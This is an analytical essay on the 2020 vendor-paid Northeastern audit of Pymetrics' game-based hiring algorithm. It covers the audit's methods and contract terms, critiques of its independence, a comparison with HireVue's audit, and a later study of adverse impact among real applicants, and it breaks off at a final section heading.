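# The Pymetrics audit and the dispute over vendor-paid algorithm audits

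## What the Northeastern auditors tested at Pymetrics and what they found

In 2020 Pymetrics, which builds hiring algorithms and sells employers access to them, paid Northeastern University to audit its applicant-screening tool. The auditors reported that the tool passed, and people have argued about the value of that finding ever since. Ryan Carrier, who directs the audit-certification group ForHumanity, denies in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that such reports are audits. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that Black applicants were recommended at a substantially lower rate, which is called adverse impact, in about a tenth of the job positions the researchers could test.

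Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and many buy them from the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues analysed Pymetrics data covering 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, in which the average position drew 2,404 applications. Hiring managers cannot read that many, so if the algorithm does not recommend an applicant, a human will probably never read their application.

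### How the tool worked

Most of what outsiders know about the tool as it was in 2020 comes from two documents by the audit team, which the computer scientist Christo Wilson led. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is the final report the team gave Pymetrics when the work ended. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed conference paper that followed in March 2021. Four of its eight authors worked at Pymetrics.

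Pymetrics judged applicants on how they played twelve online games, which it had adapted from published psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses these games. They are supposed to bring out traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and altruism, and each one yields several numbers ("features") per player, 64 in all in the code that the auditors read. For each job, Pymetrics then built a separate model:

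1. An analyst from Pymetrics asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured performance.
2. The employer's high performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, played the games. Their results formed the "in group".
3. A data scientist at Pymetrics drew a comparison set, the "out group", from the company's database of over 2 million past players, so as to approximate the people likely to apply.
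4. The data scientist trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two sets of data points, to tell the in group from the out group.
5. The data scientist ran the model on a "bias group", usually over 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and gender, and compared how often each demographic group passed.

Steps 4 and 5 ran together: the software tried many combinations of features to find the one that predicted best with the smallest gap between groups. If no combination was both accurate and fair enough, the analyst went back to the employer to reconsider which employees should serve as examples, or Pymetrics released nothing.

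A model built this way gives high scores to applicants who play the games like the employer's best current staff. If those staff are mostly white men, the model may end up favouring white men, even without any information about race or gender. Pymetrics used the bias group to check for this before releasing a model.

Pymetrics usually sorted applicants into three bands: "Not Recommended" below the 50th percentile of scores, "Recommended" from the 50th to the 70th, and "Highly Recommended" above that. Employers could ask for different cut-offs.

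### The four-fifths rule and the claim under audit

The fairness test compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool recommends, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool recommends 50% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 42/50, or 0.84.

The US four-fifths rule sets the threshold at 0.8, so the tool passes in the first case and fails in the second. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. According to EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger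 one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance.

Frida Polli, who headed Pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. The rule's legal standing has weakened a good deal since the audit. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying the change would not affect how other agencies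 apply them. In 2020, before these changes, the four-fifths rule was the obvious yardstick for a US hiring tool.

Pymetrics claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the bias group, for both gender and race, with the cut-off at either the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores. Testing both matters because the ratio can change with the cut-off. Suppose a model passes 50% of one group and 42% of another at the lower cut-off, and 30% and 22% at the higher one. The gap is eight percentage points both times, but the ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.73, so the model would fall short of 0.8 for an employer who interviews only candidates above the higher cut-off.

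The claim also concerned past players Pymetrics had assembled for the purpose, not the people who would later apply for a given job.

### A cooperative audit

Researchers usually distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own employees, from external audits, done by outsiders with no ties to the company and no special access. The Northeastern team fit neither description because they did not work for Pymetrics, but the company let them read its code. Wilson and colleagues call this a cooperative audit and think theirs may be the first publicly documented fairness audit of this kind.

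In a classic audit, the company does not know that anyone is testing it, but Pymetrics had agreed to the scope in a contract. To recover some of the surprise, the auditors kept their methods secret. Pymetrics knew that they would examine how it trained and tested its models, and that they might use synthetic data. When the auditors needed technical help or extra datasets, they asked without explaining why.

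Pymetrics first gave the auditors a day of briefings and a set of internal manuals. It then supplied the source code and eight "notebooks", documents that combine program code with its output and that Pymetrics data scientists fill in as they build a model. One was a blank template. Six came from recent client projects. Pymetrics had picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing. The last notebook came with the full data behind its model, including the bias group, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. After finishing their analysis, they watched live as a Pymetrics data scientist trained, tested and released a model, to confirm that the code they had read matched the code in use.

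The auditors used several projects to examine Pymetrics' general procedure, but all their statistical results come from one project's data.

### The five questions

The auditors read the code by hand and found that it did what the manuals described. It correctly calculated the impact ratio for all seven groups that the EEOC defines (men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people) and showed the results to the data scientist several times along the way. The code was consistent across projects, except for the notebook that Pymetrics had heavily modified for one client.

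The models did not use race or gender as inputs. The data for the in group and out group contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-in for it, such as a postal code. Only the bias group's data included demographics, and Pymetrics used it to evaluate features and models, not to train them. This rules out direct discrimination in the narrow sense, but a model can still pick up gender from how people play the games. Wilson and colleagues found that between 19 and 30 of the 64 features differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. Preventing discrimination therefore depends heavily on the test on the bias group.

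The auditors tested whether a dishonest employer with complete control over the in group could trick the system into releasing a biased model. Such an employer might submit only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The team built synthetic in groups to simulate this kind of manipulation, some with disproportionately many players from particular demographic groups. Every attempt failed. Either the search found no model that met the four-fifths rule and the process stopped, or it found one that did, and the attacker gained nothing.

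This is reassuring, though not very surprising given the design. The employer supplies the training data but has no influence over the bias group, so manipulated data can distort the model without changing the test the model must pass. The attacks mainly showed that every path through the code leads to that test, and bypassing it would take someone inside Pymetrics.

The software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing a biased model, by accident or on purpose. They could train a model in the notebook, skip the fairness check and upload the result, and the production system did not repeat the check. Pymetrics relied on people instead. The data scientist had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions, copy the accuracy figures and pass rates into it, and explain in writing any significant departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and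 the notebook. The auditors judged that this gave "a reasonable level of assurance", since a deliberate breach would now need two people to collude.

That finding is a judgement about how the procedure was designed, and it has the least evidence behind it of the five. The auditors had excluded insider attacks from the audit, so they never tried to get a bad model past a reviewer, and they report no figures on how often reviewers caught mistakes.

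The auditors did more statistical work on whether the preparation of the data hid any bias than on any other question. They concentrated on missing values, which occur when players skip games or lose their connection. By default, Pymetrics dropped anyone with more than two games missing and filled the remaining gaps with the median, the middle value for all players. This is harmless if every group has the same gaps and plays in the same way, but neither was true. Black players tended to have more missing values than others, so the software filled in more of their results with a median that might not describe them.

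The auditors then tested how well the median worked as a substitute for missing values. They took the 8,120 players with complete records from the 10,786 in the bias group and deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random. They then filled the gaps using seven different methods and compared the results with the original values. The median was the least accurate method, and the most accurate was a decision tree, which predicts a missing value from the player's other results.

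A poor method of filling gaps in the data could have made an unfair model look fair, so the team reran Pymetrics' original model on bias groups whose gaps they had filled using each of the better methods. The model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, beyond the 70th that the claim required. The flawed method therefore did not change the verdict on this model.

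Finally, the team trained new models on the better data, and the two documents report the results somewhat differently. In the final report, the decision-tree version was the fairest at the 80th percentile, but its recall, the share of true high performers that a model identifies, fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Another method, "extra trees", roughly matched the original on fairness and had slightly higher recall, at 0.77. The auditors suggested it might be the best choice but warned that the result might not carry over to other datasets. The conference paper omits these figures and says only that no alternative outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. The differences are small, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that there was some room for improvement.

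### The verdict and its limits

The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", with qualifications. Several concern matters they left out, including the validity of the games and any definition of fairness other than the four-fifths rule, and three more apply to the tests they ran.

- They assumed good faith. Pymetrics chose the notebooks and supplied the data, and apart from the live demonstration the team had no independent way to check that these matched its everyday practice.
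- They could speak only for the summer of 2020, and not for earlier or later versions of the tool.
- They made no claim about customised models. For some clients Pymetrics added or removed features, changed which groups it tested, or replaced the four-fifths rule with another standard.

The auditors also could not confirm that the bias group resembled real applicants. It contained only people who had played the games before and had agreed to state their race and gender. Pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players answered the demographic survey. It also shared an internal study of about 40,000 people at four clients, in which willingness to answer did not seem to vary between groups, and figures showing players from 191 countries and models for 16 of 23 major occupational categories. Wilson and colleagues found "some reassurance" in this, but no guarantee that the group was diverse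 enough for every job.

The auditors pointed to back-testing for the remaining risk, in which Pymetrics rechecked a released model on the people who had actually applied and withdrew it if it failed. They thought this was a reasonable safeguard but had not audited it.

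## Whether an audit paid for by the vendor can be independent

Pymetrics paid for the audit, supplied the material for it and agreed with the auditors beforehand on what they would not question. Wilson and colleagues wrote that taking the company's money would raise "legitimate concerns about our objectivity", and they explained why they took it in both the final report and the conference paper.

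### The auditors' case for taking payment

The audit team's main worry about working for free was the precedent it would set. Few outsiders had ever audited a company's algorithms with its cooperation, and the team hoped others would copy the arrangement. If the team had gone unpaid, people might have concluded that only unpaid audits are objective. Many academics and investigative journalists can't afford to work on those terms without a grant from a government or foundation, so there would be fewer auditors. The team also thought it exploitative to ask the graduate students who did part of the work to do it for nothing.

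These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they justify payment by the audited company only where no neutral funder is available. Wilson and colleagues make that point about auditors in general, not about their own case. Their conference paper acknowledges partial support from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder.

The auditors accepted the money on conditions after taking advice from other academics. It went to Northeastern as a research grant, rather than to the auditors as contractors, so the university had some oversight. Pymetrics paid in full before it received the findings. The auditors kept final editorial control and the right to publish unfavorable results, and only the company's source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. Wilson posts the contract, work plan, budget and a non-compete agreement on *Algorithm Audits*, a page on his website.

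### The terms of the contract

The contract between Northeastern University and Pymetrics covered work from March 26 to July 31, 2020. Pymetrics owed $104,465 in three nearly equal instalments, due on signing, on April 30, and within 30 days of the completion date. The final report was due within 60 days of completion. For a July 31 completion, the last payment was due by August 30 and the report by September 29.

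The payment schedule made it likely, but didn't guarantee, that the auditors would be paid in full before they delivered their findings. If they had finished early, they could have delivered them with a third of the fee outstanding. They seem to have finished late, since the final report includes company figures running to October 2020, and their account of the order of events is plausible. The report's summary is less careful, describing all payments as "up-front" although a later section describes instalments.

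Several terms protect the auditors:

- Wilson alone decided how to do the work, and no payment depended on the result.
- The university had "full and final editorial control" over its reports, and Pymetrics could not edit them or stop their publication.
- If Pymetrics shared the final report, it had to share all of it, so it could not circulate only the flattering pages.

Either side could also end the agreement on 90 days' notice, but this gave Pymetrics limited leverage over the auditors. Notice given after May 2 would have taken effect only after the research ended, and Pymetrics would still have had to pay the costs the university had already incurred.

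Other terms weaken the auditors' position. Pymetrics had 30 days to review any publication in advance for patentable inventions and trade secrets, and the university had to remove proprietary information on request. The published final report therefore lacks its section on how Pymetrics trained its models, although the conference paper includes a version without the proprietary details. If the findings were negative, Pymetrics could use the 30 days to start fixing the problem and have its fixes recorded in the publication.

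Wilson and colleagues modelled this on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw give the company time to repair it before they go public. The delay protects users, because attackers could exploit the flaw as soon as they heard of it. The comparison fits a hiring tool less well, because a biased model harms applicants whether or not anyone has heard about it. Applicants gain from a quick repair but not from the delay in publication. Not every auditor accepts such terms. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, has declined audits when the company being audited demanded to review them before release.

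The rules on data matter because they prevented anyone, including the auditors, from rerunning the analysis later. The university had to delete Pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the completion date, and the team could not use it for any other purpose, "even a continuation of this project".

Pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement* with Wilson was less restrictive than it sounds. For six months after the project, he could not take a job with a competitor if the job would rely on what he had learned from Pymetrics' confidential material. He remained free to consult on algorithmic fairness. Neither agreement stopped the auditors from taking more work from Pymetrics afterwards, and the prospect of that work seems a more likely reason for an auditor to be lenient with a client.

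The work plan attached to the contract adopted Pymetrics' own definition of fairness, the four-fifths rule, but it was in one respect broader than the audit that followed. Under the plan, the auditors would get five sets of real, anonymised candidate data for bias testing, and a walk-through of the review that Pymetrics carried out once a model had been live for about a year. Wilson and colleagues report statistical results from only one client project, list back-testing as out of scope, and don't explain the difference from the plan. The narrower scope mattered because Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact among real applicants.

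### How much Pymetrics knew about the tests

The auditors also based their claim to independence on Pymetrics not knowing their plans in advance. Wilson writes that the company did not know which tests the team planned, and the final report's summary says the same about the team's methods and specific questions.

Before the audit began, Pymetrics had a written outline of one of the tests, the later attacks with synthetic in-groups. The work plan states that the university "will" test the software with synthetic training data, and gives the example of a sample that is "100% white men", or 90%. The conference paper states only that Pymetrics knew the auditors "might" use synthetic data.

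The advance notice probably did little harm. Pymetrics could have prepared for this test only by giving the auditors code it didn't really use, and the team watched a live demonstration partly to rule that out. The plan also doesn't mention missing values, so the most extensive statistical work in the audit may well have surprised Pymetrics. Still, the secrecy was only partial, and the auditors should have said so.

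### Who wrote the two documents

The four auditors wrote the final report alone. After the audit, they and Pymetrics agreed to write the conference paper together. The paper's four co-authors from Pymetrics included Polli, the chief executive, and Kelly Trindel, whom the contract names as the company's technical representative for the audit.

In a footnote, Wilson and colleagues say that Pymetrics contributed to the "background, design, and discussion" of the paper but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. "Design" could refer to the section on how they designed the audit, where they defend taking payment. But most of that section closely follows the final report, so Pymetrics is very unlikely to have been the section's main author.

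Comparing the two documents supports the footnote on the whole. The verdict is the same in both, and so are the main results, apart from the omitted figures on alternative models. The descriptions of the company differ more:

- In the final report, Pymetrics' service is designed to "filter out applicants" before the interview stage. In the paper, it is designed to "surface the applicants with the greatest potential".
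- The final report warns that relying on the four-fifths rule may put legal compliance above the values of everyone else involved, such as job seekers. In the paper, it may put compliance above "other concepts of fairness", and the job seekers have gone.
- Both documents list data privacy as something the team did not examine. The paper adds that Pymetrics has an information security programme that complies with an international standard.

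Overall, the changes make the paper somewhat more favourable to Pymetrics, and this is the version that passed peer review. But not every change favours the company. For example, the paper is more explicit that the production system did not repeat the fairness check. It isn't possible to tell who made which change, and peer reviewers or a page limit may account for some of them.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

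*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) made the fullest case against the arrangement. The reply appeared at FAccT, the academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which had accepted the Pymetrics paper the year before. It lists "pymetrics" among its keywords.

Young and colleagues grant that the auditors were open about the funding and the limits on scope, but they object that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Pymetrics provided the money and the definition of fairness, and its chief executive is the paper's last author, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims.

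One argument against the independence of vendor-paid audits comes from medicine, where reviews of clinical trials have repeatedly found that company funding goes with results that favour the company. The individual trials can be rigorous, but the skew comes from which results researchers publish and how they interpret them.

A pattern across many drug trials can't show whether one audit is sound, but it suggests where to look for problems. The paper gives much the same results as the final report but frames them more kindly, as that pattern would predict. The contract allowed the four auditors to publish a critical paper without the company's consent, but nothing obliged them to, and it is hard to imagine Polli as a coauthor of one.

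Selection also occurs when companies decide whether to commission an audit, before there is a contract that could prevent it. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers advise against an audit. They fear it will find a problem the company can't fix, after which the company can no longer plead ignorance. If so, the vendors who do commission audits are mostly those who expect to pass. A pass can still be decent evidence about the vendor that paid for the audit, but even many passes would be weak evidence about the industry.

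Some of the critics' other points are weaker. The critics suggest that FAccT's reviewers may not have known about the funding, since the conference did not require full funding disclosures at the review stage in 2021 and reviewers do not see authors' names. However, the published paper still says "Major University" where it describes the contract and the payment, which looks like a leftover from the anonymised draft. If so, the reviewers could read that Pymetrics had paid, but would not have known that half the authors worked for the company. Young and colleagues also note that Wilson sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper, but offer no evidence that this affected the decision.

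They also argue that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, where it described the product as "independently audited". They cite a Pymetrics blog post by Trindel dated May 13, 2020, ten months before the conference. If that date is right, the post can't support their claim, though it would show that Pymetrics was publicising the audit before there were any results. The contract allowed this by letting Pymetrics use the university's name in an initial press release about the existence and purpose of the project.

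The critics disclose a tie of their own, a social relationship with the founder of Parity, which they describe as a competitor of Pymetrics.

They make three demands of the conference, not of auditors. They want FAccT to manage conflicts of interest beyond individual disclosure, starting with a field-wide registry of research funding. They want it to include many more activists and advocates, possibly as a majority of participants. And they want it to host open disagreement, for instance in formal debates, instead of presenting industry-funded and critical work together as if they carried the same authority.

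Only the demand about conflicts of interest directly concerns audits, and a registry would reveal who pays for an audit without changing who pays. The medical guidelines that Young and colleagues cite go further and include independent review and shielding students from the conflict. Shielding students is hard to reconcile with the auditors' case, in which the students' labour was a reason to take the company's money.

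### "A consulting gig"

Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity told HR Brew that an audit needs independent standards, certified practitioners and "no feedback loop" to the company. He said the work bought by Pymetrics and HireVue, another hiring-software vendor, lacked these and was "a consulting gig".

The contract supports his point about feedback. The work plan required the auditors to give Pymetrics "suggestions for potential improvements", and they suggested a better way of filling in missing data. On standards, Wilson himself told HR Brew that AI audits lacked "a sustained ecosystem" to support and direct them.

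Carrier's organisation runs a certification course for AI auditors, so it has an interest in a strict definition. The definition is reasonable, and financial auditors work to a similar one. But if no accepted standard existed in 2020, nobody could have carried out an AI audit that year by that definition, and the label is no use for telling a careful review from a careless one. The comparison with HireVue is more useful for that.

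### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that records candidates answering interview questions and can score their answers. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which later stopped analysing facial expressions in new assessments. In January 2021 HireVue released an audit by ORCAA.

*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that ORCAA gave HireVue mostly good marks but urged it to investigate possible bias against some accents. Minority candidates were also more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software struggled to score and disproportionately sent to human reviewers. Kahn acknowledges that damage control may have been part of HireVue's motive, but still thinks the company set an example that other businesses should follow.

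The two audits had little in common beyond a paying vendor, as the accounts in The Markup, HR Brew and TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring* make clear:

| | Pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Academic computer scientists | A specialist consultancy |
| Method | Reading code, simulated attacks, statistical tests | Interviews with stakeholders, document review, trying out the assessment |
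| Examined source code | Yes | No |
| Scope | Fairness checks on game-based screening before release | One assessment for early-career candidates |
| Access to the report | Open, with one section redacted | Open to those who accept HireVue's terms |
| Auditor's freedom to comment | Broad, except on code, data and manuals | O'Neil said she could not comment |

HireVue also paid a separate firm to assess validity, which the Northeastern team did not attempt.

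In a press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA as finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Critics called this a PR stunt because ORCAA had examined only one use of the software. HireVue replied that it had made this limit clear in the press release and that ORCAA had asked for the narrow focus. Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, defended that choice to TechTarget, saying that if one audit seems too narrow, it may be better to audit more uses than to audit each one less deeply. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected that HireVue made readers accept a nondisclosure agreement before downloading the report. HireVue disputed that description, but its chief data scientist said the company did not want people to quote the report "haphazardly".

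The Northeastern audit was clearly better on access and openness. Polli told TechTarget that the two audits were "night and day" because hers had passed peer review, covered the entire platform and included the code. She is right about the code, but the peer-reviewed account is a paper she co-wrote, and the team did not audit the entire platform. They excluded Pymetrics' other products, its newer reasoning games, its customised models and its back-testing.

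Others saw the same weakness in both audits. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, argued that vendors can interfere with and misrepresent audits because auditors depend on them financially. She also criticised the cooperative approach for testing only whether a tool works as intended. Polli answered that the cooperation was limited to access to code and that Northeastern had full publishing rights. The contract supports her on publishing, but the two sides also cooperated by agreeing on the audit's scope, which determined the questions the auditors would ask. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There’s No Easy Fix* (2021) also warned that audits may overlook certain types of bias.

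When Polli cited the audit in the press, she tended to leave out its limits. In the Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022), she said that Northeastern experts had audited the company's algorithms to ensure they don't inadvertently discriminate. She cited the audit in similar terms in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, while welcoming a New York law on hiring tools. The auditors had checked only whether Pymetrics' process enforced one rule, before release, on past players. The contract required Pymetrics to describe its relationship with the university accurately and barred it from editing the final report, but did not cover how it summarised the findings to reporters.

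## Whether a fairness-only audit shows that a hiring tool is fair

The Northeastern auditors tested whether Pymetrics enforced the four-fifths rule when it built its models. Applicants and employers would also want to know whether the tool treats actual applicants equally and whether the games reveal anything about who can do the job.

### What the audit left out

Wilson and colleagues agreed with Pymetrics beforehand not to question several of its choices:

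- the four-fifths rule as the definition of fairness, and the impact ratio as the measure
- the race, ethnicity and gender categories, which come from the EEOC
- testing each group separately, and not combinations such as Black women
- checking models for bias after training, instead of using methods that reduce bias before or during training

Testing race and sex separately, without their combinations, can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white men, white women and Black men, but only 36% of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The tool then recommends 43% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.86, and the ratio of Black to white applicants is the same. Both ratios meet the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Black women compared with everyone else is only 0.72.

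Pymetrics had expressed interest in studying combinations. According to Wilson and colleagues, the parties left them out because regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard could have led to a legal dispute. That is a reason not to enforce the standard, but the auditors could still have reported the figures. A bad figure, however, might have helped someone sue an employer.

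The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure human abilities, whether those abilities matter for job performance, or whether another kind of assessment would be fairer or more accurate. They said these questions were beyond their expertise as computer scientists. And they did not audit back-testing, the yearly check of released models on real applicants.

### The case for a narrow audit

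Wilson and colleagues think the audit succeeded largely because Pymetrics had already documented practices that outsiders could check objectively. They think auditors should insist on such documentation, because without a benchmark it is hard to say what passing would mean. They also point out that US regulators, not Pymetrics, had proposed the benchmark.

The first argument is good because researchers have many definitions of fairness, some of them mathematically incompatible, and an auditor who chose one after seeing the data could get almost any verdict. Testing a specific claim made in advance avoids this problem, since the claim can turn out to be false.

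The appeal to regulators is weaker. Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule has never been law. Agencies used it to decide which employers to examine more closely, while courts usually want to know whether a gap could be due to chance, which the ratio doesn't measure. If a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67. The ratio is the same if the firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but in that case changing one decision for each sex would reverse the result.

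The rule also covers only the first step of a discrimination case. Even if the employer then shows that the practice is job-related, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business as well. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen criticise AI researchers for mistaking this part of the law for the whole.

Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies did not require a validity study if a test had no adverse impact. A vendor whose tool met the four-fifths rule could therefore often avoid showing that the tool worked.

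### Whether the games measure anything relevant

An employer who had enough applicants and chose among them by lottery would meet the four-fifths rule without learning anything about them. Rejected applicants would have a reasonable complaint even if every group were rejected at the same rate.

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, argue that auditors must ask whether a tool's purpose makes sense, as well as whether it works as intended. They cite the Northeastern paper as an example of an audit confined to bias between legally protected groups. One of their illustrations is software that judges applicants' trustworthiness from their faces in video interviews. If faces don't reveal trustworthiness, equal pass rates across groups do not make the software valid.

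They propose a worksheet on which an auditor records what a tool is for, what data it uses, how it works, what assumption it rests on, and where that assumption came from. They filled one in for Pymetrics using public information. They listed the assumption that gameplay predicts job success and traced it to eugenics, through the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

The assumption is testable, and an audit of whether the tool works should test it. The history is much weaker evidence, because an idea's origins don't show whether game scores predict performance, and Sloane and colleagues offer no data on that.

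Wilson and colleagues don't really disagree about validity. They call it an open question how well the games assess applicants' fit for a job, and they urged Pymetrics to publish validation results that it had shown them in confidence. The models they trained also had to meet Pymetrics' minimum standard of accuracy, but accuracy here meant distinguishing an employer's high performers from a sample of past players, not from its weaker employees. A model could do well by detecting traits that distinguish a bank's staff from other people, even if those traits don't make them good at their jobs.

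Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, treats validity as the central question. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Neither the audit of Pymetrics' games nor the large study that followed it provides an independent answer.

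### Results for real applicants

That study, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at the 156 employers. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection.

The results pass when pooled over all positions. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. The paper's tables give 0.839 for Black applicants, which is evidently an average of the ratios at individual positions, because they also give 0.962 for white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate and would therefore have a pooled ratio of exactly 1.

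Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, which they measured with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, the researchers also applied the standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

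| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions analysed | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Further recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

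Without the correction, the shares of positions rise to 17.6% and 8.5%. The affected positions account for a larger share of applications than of positions, no doubt partly because a gap is easier to establish statistically when a job has many applicants.

The tool did much better on gender. Only 17 positions, or 1.75%, showed adverse impact against women, and one did against men. The results look worse for combinations of race and gender, which the audit had excluded. 43.84% of Black women's applications and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their combined group. Some of the increase arises because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the top group's rate. But the disparity is sizeable, and nobody could have found it under the audit's terms.

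Comparing groups also can't show whether the same people keep being rejected. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each application independently had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies.

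One likely reason is that Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep scoring the same data. When the researchers had Pymetrics run 495 models on a sample of past applicants, each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52. But in a simulation of more realistic applications, people needed to apply to 25 positions to get their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A tool could create this risk equally for people of every race and still meet the four-fifths rule.

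### How pooling hides a disparity

An invented example with two jobs shows how a vendor can pass overall while failing at a particular job:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Job 2 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83 for white applicants |
| Pooled | 700 of 1,200 (58.3%) | 680 of 1,200 (56.7%) | 0.97 for Black applicants |

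Job 1 clearly fails, with a z of 5.2, but Job 2 somewhat favors Black applicants and most of them applied there, so the pooled ratio is nearly perfect. Pooling doesn't change the outcome for the 120 Black applicants whom the tool rejected for Job 1, and their chances at a different job, perhaps with a different employer, have no bearing on whether Job 1's employer discriminated. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that because the US guidelines exist to identify discrimination by a single employer, pooling a vendor's clients is at best an incomplete way to apply them.

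Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives a similar example in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Even without such a reversal, pooling can hide a problem by diluting a few bad positions among many acceptable ones. This dilution probably matters a good deal here, since only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

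### Why the study does not refute the audit

The auditors tested a model on the bias group, Pymetrics' set of past players, before release. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job's applicants. A model can pass on the bias group and fail on a job's applicants, because the applicants are not a random sample of past players. An employer might, for example, find most of its white applicants through universities and most of its Black applicants through job sites. Those two groups of applicants could play the games differently even if Black and white players in general do not.

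Wilson and colleagues had warned about this gap. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the audit supported Pymetrics' claim about how it trained its models. Their project page is less accurate. It links to the audit paper as earlier research that found little adverse impact because it studied all the vendor's data as a whole, but that describes an analysis by Pymetrics' own researchers. The auditors did not pool results across jobs.

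The findings are harder to reconcile with back-testing. If Pymetrics was rechecking released models on real applicants and withdrawing those that failed, it is surprising that 82 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants. Pymetrics ran the check once a year, so it may have caught some of these models only after months of use. It may also have pooled the applicants for every position that shared a model, since the data contain only 555 models for 1,746 positions. Both explanations are guesses, because Bommasani and colleagues don't report which models Pymetrics withdrew.

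### Limits of the study

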